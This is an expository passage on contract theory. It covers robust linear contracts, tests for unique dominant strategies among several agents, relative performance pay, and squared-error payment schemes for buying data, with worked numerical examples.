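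In their model, both parties have constant absolute risk aversion, and the agent continuously controls the average rate at which output grows while random shocks push it up and down. The principal may base pay on the whole history. As Carroll's 2012 paper explains, the best contract nevertheless depends only on the final total, and it is linear. A simplified version with one success or failure a day shows why:

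1. Money already earned doesn't change anyone's attitude to risk, so the principal and the agent face the same problem every morning.
2. The best reward for a success is therefore the same every day.
3. Adding up the days gives a fixed sum plus a constant amount for each success, which is linear in the total.

The slope then follows from the trade-off between incentives and risk.

Holmström and Milgrom believed that linear contracts are popular because they are robust, though they conceded that their model didn't show this as well as they would have liked. Carroll argues that their linearity result comes mostly from assuming that conditions don't change over time. If wealth affected the agent's choices, or if effort mattered more in the last week than in the first, the best daily reward could vary. Holmström and Milgrom's argument is still a good reason to distrust a sharp payment threshold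 whenever the agent can track his own progress.

### When the principal doesn't know all the agent's options

In Carroll's argument, the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects that there are others, and judges each contract by the lowest profit it could produce. Both parties are risk neutral, and payments can't be negative.

Suppose the one productive action the principal knows about costs the agent 25. It yields 200 a quarter of the time, 100 half of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 100. A bonus of 100 for an output of 200 just covers the agent's cost on average, and the principal expects to keep the whole surplus of 75. But suppose the agent also has a free shortcut that yields 200 with a 1% chance and 0 otherwise. The shortcut gives him 1 on average, compared with 0 from the intended action after subtracting its cost, so he takes the shortcut and the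 principal's expected profit drops to 1.

Now suppose the principal pays the agent half of the output. The agent expects 50 − 25 = 25 from the known action, so he will choose another action only if it gives him at least 25. His expected pay from that action must then be at least 25, so expected output is at least 50 and the principal keeps at least 25, whatever other actions exist. In general, if the known action costs k and has expected output Y, the best slope is √(k/Y) and the principal's guaranteed profit is (√Y − √k)².

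Nonlinear contracts can't guarantee the principal more profit than linear ones. The proof uses a graph of payment against output. Any action the agent takes corresponds to an average of points on this graph. The principal knows only that the average payment must be at least what the agent can already guarantee himself. If every average that meets this condition leaves the principal a profit of at least v, then some straight line on or above the graph also guarantees v. Paying along this line gives the agent at least as much at every output, so he can still guarantee himself at least as much as before. The principal can then lower the line until the payment for zero output is zero, which saves money without changing the agent's choice.

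Limited liability is essential here too. Without it, the principal would sell the job to the agent for the surplus from the known actions, 75 in the example. Other assumptions matter less. Carroll shows that a linear contract is still optimal if the agent has at most one unknown action, or if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output. With risk-averse parties, the line relates the agent's utility to the principal's instead of money to money. Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts doesn't help. The result fails if the unknown actions must all be close to the known ones, because the danger in other contracts comes from shortcuts very different from the known actions.

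If the agent has no hidden options, the principal gives up a third of the payoff for the guarantee, getting 50 from the linear contract instead of 75 from the bonus.

### When the principal knows only average outcomes

A principal may know what the agent can do and what each effort produces on average, but not how the outcomes vary. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, proves that a linear contract again gives the best worst-case profit in this case. Earlier work proved this for a single outcome, and Zuo extended it to agents with several tasks.

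For the proof with one outcome, suppose output lies between 0 and some maximum, and compare any non-linear contract with the linear contract that makes the same payments at those two ends. If output is always either 0 or the maximum, the two contracts pay the same and lead to the same effort. The linear contract gives the principal the same profit under every other distribution with the same averages, so the non-linear contract can't have a better worst case. Any positive payment the linear contract makes at zero output doesn't affect effort, so the principal can remove it.

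With several tasks, Zuo uses a plane to find the linear contract, because there are no two end points to connect with a line. Zuo calculates the highest average pay the agent could get at each effort under any distribution with the right mean, then finds the effort where this maximum exceeds the effort cost by the most. A plane that touches the maximum-pay surface at that point and lies above it elsewhere gives the linear contract.

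Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, instead considers a principal who has a firm view of how output varies but doesn't know what the agent believes. In one example, output lies between 0 and 160, and the principal is certain that low, medium and high effort produce exactly 40, 80 and 120. The agent agrees about the averages but may believe that output varies around them. The three efforts cost him 0, 8 and 20. A linear payment with a slope of 0.3 leads him to choose high effort whatever he believes about that variation, and leaves the principal with 84.

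If medium effort costs only 5, the slope has to rise to 0.375 and the principal's profit falls to 75. The principal then does better by paying the agent everything above 80 and nothing below it. Depending on his beliefs, the agent chooses either medium effort, and the principal pays nothing, or high effort, and the principal pays 40. The principal expects a profit of 80 either way. In general, Rosenthal finds that the best contract is a straight line with a floor at zero. If extreme outcomes are possible, the floor no longer helps. Raising the maximum output in the example from 160 to 250 makes the plain contract c + a·y optimal again, with c set so that the worst possible outcome pays zero.

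This doesn't contradict Zuo's result, because Rosenthal's principal trusts her own forecast when she calculates her costs. Suppose instead that medium effort actually produces 0 or 160 with equal probability, while high effort always produces 120. Under the contract that pays everything above 80, the agent chooses medium effort and collects 40 on average, leaving the principal with an average of only 40. A principal who doubts her own forecast as well as the agent's should prefer the slope of 0.375.

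Zuo also considers a team whose members share one outcome. Dai and Toikka had already extended Carroll's approach to this problem. Zuo counts a set of efforts as a robust equilibrium only if it is a Nash equilibrium under every distribution with the given averages. If even one member's contract isn't of the form c + a·y, the only robust equilibrium is for everyone to do nothing. This is because wherever a payment schedule bends, some distribution makes that member's expected pay flat around his current effort, so he can work slightly less without lowering his expected pay.

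The theorem assumes that every member is essential, meaning that expected output is zero if any member makes no effort. Members of a real team on a bonus scheme could still have an equilibrium with positive effort if they share a particular belief about the odds, so the theorem doesn't imply that such a team would stop working. Under linear pay, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to make any effort, because an essential member's effort produces nothing when everyone else makes none.

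### How much a linear contract can lose

A principal who does know the distribution may pay heavily for this safety. Suppose payments can't be negative and the agent can choose among these three actions:

| Output | Cost to the agent | Surplus | Slope needed | Principal's profit from linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

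A principal who pays 97.2 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise gets 2.8. With linear pay she gets 1 whichever action she aims for, because each better action requires a slope that gives the agent the extra surplus. Each action added in the same pattern raises the best contract's profit by 0.9 and leaves the linear contract's profit unchanged. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier research establishing that the worst-case ratio between the two profits grows in proportion to the number of actions.

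That pattern needs finely tuned costs, and Alon and colleagues show that it is fragile. In their model, the agent's cost per unit of effort is private, and the principal knows only its distribution. Linear contracts then earn a constant fraction of the best possible profit, provided that the few lowest-cost agents don't account for nearly all of the available surplus. The large gap can return even when costs range from 1 to 100 if only agents very close to 1 are worth employing, because the principal then in effect knows the cost. When the distribution of outcomes is private as well as the cost, linear contracts can lose a factor that grows with the number of agent types, even if each type has only two actions.

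For smooth problems, Zuo calculates exactly how the best linear contract without a fixed transfer compares with the first best. If the principal's benefit is proportional to e^m and the agent's cost to e^n, with m below 1 and n above 1, the principal earns a fraction n^(−m/(n−m)) of the first-best profit. With quadratic costs, this fraction is 79% when the benefit grows with the square root of effort, and it falls towards a half as the benefit gets closer to proportional to effort, the same loss as when the principal couldn't charge a fee for the job. Some of this loss comes from limited liability and would remain under any contract, so the formula overstates what the principal could gain from a nonlinear contract.

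### A rule of choice

The designer can settle the question in this order:

1. If the agent is risk neutral and can pay a fee, sell him the job.
2. If he can't pay, consider a threshold or bonus only with good data on how outcomes vary at each effort, and only if the agent can't watch his progress, choose his own risks or find shortcuts. Put the payment on the outcomes that are the best evidence of effort. Then recalculate the profit for other distributions with the same averages, and keep the bonus only if its expected advantage outweighs those losses.
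3. Otherwise pay linearly, with c set so that the worst possible outcome pays zero. If the average outcome of every effort is known, choose the slope that gives the highest profit once the agent has responded. If only some of his actions are known, use √(k/Y).
4. If the agent is risk averse and limited liability doesn't bind, use the slope that balances incentives against risk, and set c so that he just accepts.

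## Testing whether each agent has a unique dominant strategy

The principal can predict a single agent's effort by comparing the agent's marginal gain with his marginal cost. With several agents, this works only if each agent's best choice of effort is the same whatever the others do.

To test this, let F(e, o) be the expected value of the variable part of one agent's payment, where e is his own effort and o stands for the efforts of all the others. F already includes the slope, so if the contract pays a times a shared output, F is a times the expected output. The agent's expected utility is

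c + F(e, o) − k(e)

The test has four steps:

1. Drop the fixed transfer c, and anything else in the payment that the agent's own effort can't affect.
2. Find the marginal payment, the rate at which F rises with the agent's own effort. If it doesn't depend on o, and F − k is strictly concave in his own effort, the effort at which marginal payment equals marginal cost is his unique dominant strategy.
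3. If the marginal payment does depend on o, check the two extremes. Zero effort is dominant if the marginal payment is always below the marginal cost, and maximum effort is dominant if it is always above.
4. If effort comes in steps, such as working or shirking, compare the target with each alternative for every combination of the others' efforts. The target is uniquely dominant if it is strictly better every time.

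### Why the fixed transfer drops out

An effort e* is dominant if, for every alternative e and every o,

c + F(e*, o) − k(e*) ≥ c + F(e, o) − k(e)

The transfer is on both sides, so it cancels:

F(e*, o) − F(e, o) ≥ k(e*) − k(e)

Moving from e to e* must raise the expected payment by at least as much as it raises the cost. Wadhwa and Dong state as a proposition that the dominant efforts depend only on the slopes. Their printed proof leaves out the effort costs, which would imply that the agent chooses the effort with the highest payment regardless of its cost. Including the costs corrects the inequality without changing the conclusion, because c cancels either way.

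The proposition assumes risk-neutral agents, but it also holds under constant absolute risk aversion.

### Efforts between the extremes

Suppose effort varies continuously and e* lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible efforts. If e* is the agent's best choice against o, the marginal payment there equals the marginal cost:

∂F/∂e (e*, o) = k′(e*)

If e* is dominant, the equation holds for every o. The right-hand side doesn't contain o, so the marginal payment at e* must be the same for all efforts of the others. We can therefore quickly reject a contract by finding two values of o that produce different marginal payments at e*.

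A contract that survives this check could still fail, because satisfying the first-order condition doesn't make an effort the agent's best. It is enough for dominance that F splits into an own part and a part for the others,

F(e, o) = G(e) + H(o)

and that G(e) − k(e) is strictly concave, so that each extra unit of effort brings a smaller net gain than the last. H(o) then cancels just as c did. The agent is left maximising G(e) − k(e), which doesn't contain o and has at most one peak.

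An agent can have a unique dominant strategy even when F doesn't split. For example, if the cost is e²/2 and F = e − o·(e − 1)²/2, with o at least zero, an effort of 1 is best for every o. But this depends on an exact coincidence. If the principal multiplies the variable payment by 0.9, the best effort is 0.9 when o is 0 and about 0.95 when o is 1, so no effort is dominant.

A principal who wants to adjust the slope does need the split. Suppose F equals a times the expected output, and for every effort in some range there is a slope that makes that effort dominant. Then the marginal output at each of those efforts can't depend on o, so expected output splits over the whole range.

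### Own output, a sum and a product

Here is the test for three linear contracts with two agents, a cost of e²/2 and noise that averages zero:

| Payment based on | F for agent 1 | Marginal payment | Agent 1's best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own output | a·e₁ | a | a |
| The sum of both efforts | a·(e₁ + e₂) | a | a |
| The product of both efforts | a·e₁·e₂ | a·e₂ | a·e₂ |

Under the sum, agent 2's effort changes how much agent 1 earns but not how much agent 1 gains from an extra unit of his own effort. An effort of a is therefore dominant with any number of agents.

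Under the product, agent 1's best effort at a slope of 0.5 is 0.5 if his colleague chooses 1, and 1 if his colleague chooses 2. Zero is best only if his colleague does nothing. Agent 1 therefore has no dominant strategy, but both agents doing nothing is a Nash equilibrium at every slope, and the only one at slopes below 1.

Even a payment based on the sum fails the test if it is a curved function of that sum. *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes a company where 3,287 of 3,795 salespeople had pay linked to their group's results although they worked alone. Their performance pay put 70% weight on a function of their own revenue and 30% on a function of group revenue, each measured against a target. If the group part had been proportional to group revenue, colleagues' sales wouldn't have affected the reward for one more sale. But both functions were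 nonlinear and had jumps, so the value of an extra sale depended on how close the group already was to the next jump.

### Zero effort and maximum effort

An agent exerting zero or maximum effort can change his effort in only one direction, so his marginal payment doesn't have to equal his marginal cost. The marginal payment can therefore vary with the others' efforts, and his strategy can still be dominant.

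Models of data buying usually set k(e) = e, so the marginal cost of effort is always 1. If the contract pays an average of a per unit of effort, zero effort is dominant when a is below 1, and maximum effort is dominant when a is above 1. When a equals 1, every effort gives the same utility. Since no value of a makes a moderate effort uniquely dominant, a buyer who wants moderate effort needs an expected payment that rises with effort at a falling rate, which the squared-error contract can provide.

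A high slope can also make maximum effort dominant under the product contract if the principal can enforce a minimum effort. Suppose both agents must choose efforts between 1 and 2. At a slope of 2 or more, agent 1's best effort is 2 even if his colleague chooses 1. At a slope of 0.5 or less, his best effort is 1 even if his colleague chooses 2. Between those slopes, his best effort depends on his colleague's, so he has no dominant strategy.

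### Where ties are allowed

The two published definitions of a unique dominant strategy differ only in how they treat ties. The strict definition, from Cai and colleagues, requires e* to give the agent higher utility than each alternative against every o. The weaker definition, from Wadhwa and Dong, requires e* to give at least as much utility as each alternative against every o, and more against at least one o. The second condition is needed because an alternative that tied with e* against every o would also be dominant, so e* would not be unique.

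Suppose effort e costs k(e) = e and can't exceed 1, and agent 1's expected variable payment is a·e₁·(1 + e₂). At a slope of a = 1, an extra unit of effort earns him 1 + e₂ and costs him 1. If agent 2 makes any effort, agent 1's best choice is full effort. If agent 2 makes none, agent 1's variable payment equals his cost at every effort level. Full effort therefore passes Wadhwa and Dong's test but fails the one used by Cai and colleagues. The failure matters because there is also an equilibrium in which neither agent makes any effort. At a slope of 1.01, extra effort always earns more than it costs, so that equilibrium disappears.

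The definitions agree whenever F − k is strictly concave in the agent's own effort, since he then can't have two best efforts. A designer should worry about ties mainly when effort comes in steps or when marginal payment and marginal cost are both constant. In those cases, the designer should set the slope slightly above the value that creates the tie.

### Making dominance cheaper with an audit

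When agents can only work or shirk, working is dominant for an agent if he gains from it even when the other agents' choices make that gain smallest. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) shows that the principal needs to check only one case when there are two agents whose outputs are independent and who get nothing for failing. If a successful agent earns less when his colleague also succeeds, his gain from working is smallest when the colleague is most productive. If he earns more, it is smallest when the colleague is least productive.

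The shortcut can give the wrong answer when outputs are linked. In Glover's example, two division managers can each earn a bonus for succeeding alone. Working costs a manager 1 and raises his chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points if his colleague works, but by only 5 if the colleague shirks. A bonus of 10 is therefore enough for a Nash equilibrium in which both work, but making work a dominant strategy takes a bonus of more than 20.

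Glover shows that headquarters can reduce this cost by auditing both managers' efforts. The cheapest contract that makes working dominant pays a manager more when the audit suggests that his colleague shirked. This is surprising because the audit of the colleague reveals nothing about the manager's own effort, so the informativeness principle implies that his pay should not depend on it.

Suppose the audit of the colleague is right 90% of the time. Headquarters pays a bonus of 8.75 if the audit indicates that the colleague worked and 21.25 if it indicates that he shirked. On average, a manager who earns the bonus gets 10 when his colleague works and 20 when his colleague shirks, exactly enough to cover his effort in each case. Slightly increasing both amounts makes working uniquely dominant. If both managers work, each then receives barely more than 1 on average, compared with more than 2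 under a single bonus.

Glover also describes a method that needs no audit. Each manager forecasts his own division's result and earns a tiny reward if he is right. A forecast of failure raises the other manager's bonus from just over 10 to just over 20. The rewards make it best for a manager to forecast success if he worked and failure if he shirked. Once both managers expect such forecasts, working is best for each. The cost is again close to that of the original contract, but each manager now has to trust the other to recognize what is best for himself.

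### Subtracting part of a colleague's output

The cancellation that removes c also permits a simple kind of relative pay:

p₁ = c + a·(y₁ − b·y₂)

Here b is the multiple of the colleague's output that the principal subtracts. If agent 1 can't affect y₂, the subtraction doesn't change his marginal payment, and his dominant effort is the same as before. The reason for subtracting is to remove risk. If both outputs have noise with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the difference y₁ − b·y₂ has variance

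σ²·(1 − 2bρ + b²)

This is smallest at b = ρ, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ². Simply paying on the difference between the two outputs, with b = 1, can be much worse:

| Correlation | Variance with b = ρ | Variance with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96σ² | 1.6σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.75σ² | σ² |
| 0.8 | 0.36σ² | 0.4σ² |

When the correlation is below 0.5, paying on the full difference exposes the agent to more risk than ignoring the colleague altogether.

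The fixed transfer also has to change. In the earlier example of a risk-averse agent, a benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 raised the best slope to about 0.74. If the benchmark is a weather record that averages zero, the agent pays a fee of about 0.17. If it is the output of a colleague who works equally hard, the agent expects to lose about 0.43 through the subtraction, so the principal has to pay him a fixed sum of about 0.26. As with the squared-error contract, the agent has to predict his colleague's effort before signing. He would also gain 0.43 if his colleague stopped working, which gives the two a reason to collude.

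If the agents are risk neutral, removing risk has no value. Under limited liability, the subtraction costs money, because the principal has to raise c to keep payments from going below zero.

The calculation also changes if one agent's effort affects another's output. *Relative performance evaluation in spillover networks* (2024) finds that weights on colleagues' results then alter incentives as well as filtering out shared risk. Suppose each unit of agent 1's effort adds s units to y₂. His marginal payment is a·(1 − b·s), which still doesn't depend on his colleague's effort, so he still has a dominant strategy. But with b = 0.8 and s = 0.5, he works as if the slope were 0.6a. To restore his effort, the principal has to raise the slope, which brings back some of the risk, or subtract less of y₂.

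Weights on other agents' results can also protect the principal from risk. *Optimal incentive scheme for ESG disclosure* (Ben Tahar, Possamaï and Tan, 2026) models a risk-averse principal who pays a team to disclose environmental, social and governance information. The best linear contract puts weights on each agent's own signal, the other agents' signals and a traded asset linked to climate risk. These weights provide incentives and limit the variance of the total payout.

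### Prizes for the best result

A prize for the highest output also removes the effect of shared shocks, since a shock that hits both agents equally doesn't change who wins. But the prize makes the reward for extra effort depend on how close the contest is.

Suppose the agent with the higher output wins a prize of 2, effort costs e²/2, and the difference between the agents' noise is normal with standard deviation 1. Agent 1's marginal payment is 2φ(e₁ − e₂), where φ is the standard normal density. It is highest when the efforts are equal and falls as they move apart.

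| Colleague's effort | Agent's best effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 |

In the only symmetric equilibrium, both agents choose effort of about 0.80, but neither has a dominant strategy. An agent who expects to win easily works somewhat less, and one who expects a very strong rival exerts almost no effort. Kambhampati mentions salesperson-of-the-year awards as a common form of relative pay. A principal who offers one relies on the salespeople to judge one another correctly.

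With only two levels of effort, a prize can still make working dominant. For example, Glover's model has two division managers who face a common shock. Half of the time, both divisions succeed whatever the managers do. Otherwise, each manager succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks, independently of the other. Working costs a manager 1.

Headquarters needs a bonus of 5 if it pays a manager for any success, which costs 4.5 per manager on average. If it pays only a manager who succeeds while the other fails, it needs a bonus of 25, but the average cost falls to 2 because nobody collects when the common shock makes both divisions succeed. At 25, working raises a manager's expected pay by 3 if his colleague shirks and by 1, exactly his cost of effort, if his colleague works. He is indifferent in the second case, so one manager working while the other shirks is also an equilibrium.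 Any bonus above 25 makes working uniquely dominant.

### When the principal knows little about the other agents

The saving from relative pay depends on knowing how well the other agent performs. Glover considers two firms whose agents face a common shock. Each principal knows her own agent's abilities but is unsure how often the other firm's agent succeeds when he works. To guarantee effort, she has to set her agent's bonus as if the other agent were as strong as he could be, because that leaves her agent the fewest chances to be the only one who succeeds.

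In the numerical example, suppose the rival's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere within a margin of 0.8:

| Margin | Average cost of relative pay | Average cost of individual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 4.5 |

Individual pay is cheaper once the margin exceeds about 0.11. It also satisfies the dominance test automatically, because the payment doesn't depend on the other agent's effort.

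Arya, Demski and colleagues (2009), in *Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts*, found a similar pattern in auctions, where the hidden information is each bidder's willingness to pay rather than effort. The seller has to set the rules before learning how likely it is that two bidders value the item equally. Suppose this probability averages two-thirds. If the seller knows it to within one-twelfth, the best auction relies on a Nash equilibrium, even though both bidders would be better off if they always claimed a low value. With more uncertainty, the best auction makes honest bidding a dominant strategy. Beyond a margin of one-sixth, it does not use the correlation between the bidders' values.

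This is because an auction tuned to a weak correlation uses very large payments, which overpay some bidders when the correlation turns out to be stronger. Arya and colleagues also report that, when effort is hidden, a principal may do best to ignore an informative performance measure if she is too unsure how informative it is.

Kambhampati goes further by assuming, as in Carroll's argument for linear contracts, that the principal knows only some of the agents' possible actions. The model has two risk-neutral agents with limited liability and the same possible actions. Each agent either succeeds or fails, and they face no shared shocks. In the worst case, no symmetric contract based on relative performance does better than the best contract based on individual performance. If both agents find a shortcut with a low success rate, a larger share of each agent's successes occurs when the other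 fails, and relative contracts pay the most for those successes.

This supports individual pay over relative pay, but Kambhampati also proves that joint pay, which rises with the colleague's success, beats both. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, an earlier version of the same work, gives an example in which the known action costs 0.25 and always produces a success worth 1. The best individual bonus is 0.5, which guarantees the principal 0.25 per agent. Paying each agent two-thirds, but only when both succeed, raises the guarantee to one-third, because the principal pays much less when the agents take shortcuts.

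That joint contract fails the dominance test. An agent whose colleague succeeds less than 37.5% of the time expects less than 0.25 from the known action, so he would rather do nothing if doing nothing is free. The guarantee of one-third therefore assumes that the agents play the equilibrium the principal prefers. Kambhampati's more cautious joint contract gives each agent a basic share of his own output plus a bonus share that rises with his colleagues' average output. However the agents behave, provided they are rational and know that the others are too, this contract guarantees the principal at least as much as individual pay does, and more if they settle on the better outcomes, so dominance is not always necessary for a good guarantee. But the result assumes no shared shocks or risk aversion, so it doesn't count against subtracting part of a colleague's output to protect risk-averse agents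 from common risk.

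## Paying for estimates by their squared error

The squared-error contract that Cai and colleagues designed for buying data gives each worker a dominant strategy, even though his pay depends on what everyone else reports.

Suppose the buyer wants to know how pollution varies across a city and sends each worker to a different location. A worker who makes effort e, at a cost of e, reports y, the true value t at his location plus an error. The error averages zero, and its variance σ²(e) falls as effort rises.

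If m is the value that the buyer's model predicts for his location from all the other reports, she pays him

p = c − a·(y − m)²

Each worker has his own c and a.

### Separating the worker's error from everyone else's

The gap between the report and the prediction is the worker's own error minus the error in the prediction:

y − m = (y − t) − (m − t)

Squaring both sides and taking averages, written E, gives three terms:

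E(y − m)² = E(y − t)² + E(m − t)² − 2·E[(y − t)(m − t)]

The first term is the worker's own variance, σ²(e). The second is the expected squared error of the prediction, which we can call V. He can't affect V, because the buyer left his report out of the prediction. The third term is zero, because his error averages zero and is independent of the errors that went into the prediction. His expected payment is therefore

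c − a·σ²(e) − a·V

This is the split that the dominance test checks for, because the other workers' efforts matter only through V. The true value t has also dropped out, so the buyer doesn't need to know it.

The worker chooses e to maximise −a·σ²(e) − e. Marginal gain equals marginal cost when −2a·σ(e)·σ′(e) = 1. To get a target effort e, the buyer sets

a = −1/(2σ(e)·σ′(e))

This is positive because σ falls with effort, which makes σ′ negative. She then sets c to cover the expected penalty and the cost of effort:

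c = a·(σ²(e) + V) + e

Cai and colleagues assume that σ is strictly decreasing and convex, so each extra unit of effort reduces the standard deviation by less than the last. The second derivative of σ², 2(σ′)² + 2σσ″, is then positive, so the worker's utility is strictly concave in his own effort and has only one peak. Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, add that his best effort rises continuously with the slope. It starts from zero at some minimum slope and stops rising only if he reaches his maximum effort.

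### Five workers measuring the same thing

Let five workers measure a single quantity, which the buyer estimates by averaging their reports. Each worker's variance is

σ²(e) = 4·exp(−e)

With no effort the variance is 4, and every additional 0.69 units of effort halves it. The marginal payment is 4a·exp(−e), so the best effort is ln(4a). With a slope of a = 2, the best effort is ln 8, or 2.08, and the variance is 0.5. If the slope is below 0.25, the first bit of effort costs the worker more than it earns him, so he exerts none.

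The average of the other four reports has a variance of 0.5/4 = 0.125. The expected squared gap is therefore 0.625, and the expected penalty is 1.25. Adding the effort cost gives c = 3.33. Each worker receives 2.08 on average, which just covers the cost of his effort.

The same calculation for other slopes gives:

| Slope | Effort | Variance of each report | Fixed transfer | Chance of a negative payment |
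|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 1.94 | 21% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1 | 2.64 | 15% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.77 | 0.25 | 4.02 | 7% |

The last column assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2017) derived a general solution for this kind of example in *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings*. If the standard deviation is exp(−αe), effort is ln(2aα)/(2α) and the resulting variance is 1/(2aα). Multiplying the standard deviation by a constant changes the effort but not the final variance. In the example, when the slope is 2, a worker who starts from a variance of 8 instead of 4 still ends at 0.5. He exerts 0.69 more units of effort, and the buyer has to raise his fixed transfer by the same amount.

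The right slope depends on how much the buyer values accuracy. Suppose each unit of variance in her final estimate costs her 50. If she averages five reports, 1/25 of each worker's variance carries over into her estimate, so a unit of his variance costs her 50/25 = 2. With a slope of 2, he pays this amount himself, so he weighs accuracy against effort just as she would.

The formulas for a and c assume that σ is convex. Suppose instead that the first unit of effort goes into calibrating the sensor and doesn't improve the reading, after which the variance falls as before. At a slope of 0.5, marginal gain equals marginal cost at an effort of 1.69, but the worker does better by making no effort. He works only once the slope exceeds about 0.79, and his effort then jumps to about 2.15. He still has a dominant strategy at nearly every slope, but solving the first-order condition doesn't always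 give it.

### Matching the first best

Cai and colleagues prove that the contract achieves the first best. The buyer first plans as if she could dictate effort. She chooses which workers to hire, what each will measure and how hard each will work, so as to minimise the cost of estimation error plus the total cost of effort. She then calculates a and c for each worker. Each worker's unique dominant strategy is the planned effort, each expects zero surplus, and the buyer's total cost is as planned.

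No other scheme could cost less. Workers don't accept contracts that fail to cover their effort, so total expected payments can never be lower than the total cost of effort, and here the two are equal. The same limit applies to schemes that need only a Nash equilibrium, even if the workers always play the equilibrium the buyer likes best. Requiring a dominant strategy therefore doesn't raise expected payments here, whereas in Glover's example of two division managers it more than doubled the expected bonus. Here the buyer can use the fixed transfer to take back any surplus, provided the workers are risk neutral and can afford to lose money.

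The plan includes the number of workers, and if the buyer can choose that number, five is too many in the example. With five workers, estimation error costs her 5 and effort costs her 10.4, for a total of 15.4. If she hires only two and raises the slope to 12.5, each makes an effort of 3.91 and the total falls to 9.8. Under this variance function, the variance falls exponentially with effort but only in inverse proportion to the number of workers.

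The buyer needs at least two workers, because her method has to work with one report missing. With only one worker, she could base his pay only on his own report, and he would make as little effort as possible. Fitting a straight line takes at least three workers, since she needs two points to draw a line for checking the third. Cai and colleagues note an exception when everyone eventually observes the true value at one point, which can then serve as an extra report with no error.

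The errors also have to be independent. If the workers' sensors all drift in the same way, part of the error cancels out of the gap between the report and the prediction. Suppose every pair of errors in the example has a correlation of 0.3. At a slope of 2, a worker's best effort is about 1.78 if his colleagues each have a variance of 0.5, but only about 1.25 if they make no effort, so he no longer has a dominant strategy.

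The buyer must also know each worker's variance function, since she calculates the slope from it. Finally, the expected error of her method must depend only on the variances and on where the workers measure, not on the unknown function itself. Linear and polynomial regression meet this last condition.

Ridge regression shrinks its estimates towards zero to reduce noise, which introduces a bias that depends on the unknown function. The buyer therefore can't calculate her expected error, and a worker can't calculate his expected pay. Cai and colleagues have a remedy when the measurement points are fixed in advance. The bias is then the same whoever measures which point, so the buyer can ignore it when she plans. To make each worker's pay predictable, she adds a term based on the squared difference between the ridge prediction and an unbiased one, both fitted to the other workers' reports. This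 term cancels the bias on average, and it doesn't affect the worker's effort because he can't influence either prediction.

If the buyer also has to choose the measurement points, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so the computing time is likely to become prohibitive as the problem grows. But the contract can implement any plan in which each worker's effort is achievable, even if the plan isn't the best one. If the buyer finds a plan that costs 10% more than the best, the contract also costs 10% more than the best. By contrast, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which also bases each participant's payment on what the others report, can lose its incentives for honesty when the designer only approximates the best outcome.

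The problem is also much easier if the points are fixed and each worker's variance adds separately to the total error, as in linear regression. The buyer calculates the lowest combined cost of error and effort for each pairing of a worker with a point. A standard matching algorithm then quickly finds the assignment with the lowest total cost.

A buyer with a fixed budget can use the same contract. She plans for the smallest error possible with total effort within her budget, and the payments then add up to that total effort on average.

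### Deciding whether to join

If one of the five workers in the earlier example shirks completely when the slope is 2, the variance of his estimate is 4 instead of 0.5. The variance of the average that the buyer uses to check each colleague then rises from 0.125 to 0.34. A colleague's best effort is still 2.08, but his expected pay drops by 0.44. Since the colleague expected only to break even, he would now rather not have joined.

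Dominance therefore applies to effort but not to participation. A worker deciding whether to sign has some reason to trust his colleagues, because working is also the dominant strategy for each of them. But he is relying on them to be rational, on the buyer to have the right variance functions, and on enough colleagues to sign. If one worker doesn't sign and the buyer leaves the terms unchanged, each of the others loses 0.08 on average, because the buyer has only three reports to check each worker's report against.

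The buyer can remove this worry by adding 1.75 to every fixed transfer. Each colleague who shirks costs a worker 0.44, so the addition would make it worth joining and working even if all four colleagues shirked. This costs 8.75 across the five workers, on top of the 10.4 that she already pays for their effort. If everyone works as planned, the workers keep the extra money.

### When a worker owes the buyer

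The squared-error contract also violates limited liability. In the example, the payment is negative when the squared gap exceeds c/a = 1.66. With normal errors, this happens about 10% of the time even when the worker exerts exactly the planned effort.

Raising the fixed transfer c makes negative payments less likely but costs the buyer more. To bring the chance of a negative payment down to 1%, the buyer would need to set c at about 8.3, which gives each worker a surplus of about 5, more than twice the cost of his effort. No fixed transfer would eliminate negative payments, because normally distributed errors can be arbitrarily large.

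If the buyer instead pays zero whenever the formula gives a negative number, very large errors cost the worker no more than moderately large ones. At the planned effort, his marginal payment falls by about 45%, so he works less. If a colleague shirks, the fall is about 58%, because large gaps become more common. His best effort then depends on his colleagues' effort, so he no longer has a dominant strategy.

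### Paying against known answers

A buyer who already knows some of the answers can check a worker's estimates against the truth instead of against his colleagues' estimates. In the example, this removes V from the formula and lowers the fixed transfer to 3.08. A shirking colleague no longer affects anyone's pay, so a worker can decide whether to join without predicting what the others will do. With normal errors, about 8% of payments are still negative.

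In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment for crowdsourcing that is never negative. The buyer mixes a few questions with known answers, called gold standard questions, into a larger task, and the worker doesn't know which ones they are. He may skip any question. In one version there are three gold standard questions and the reward starts at 10 cents. It doubles for each of the three he answers correctly, stays the same for each he skips and drops to zero if he gets any of them wrong, so he can earn at most 80 cents.

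If a worker thinks he is right with probability q, answering a gold standard question multiplies his expected reward by 2q. He should therefore answer when q is above one-half and skip when it is below. The buyer can set a different cut-off by changing the multiplier. With a cut-off of 0.8, for example, each correct answer would multiply the reward by 1.25.

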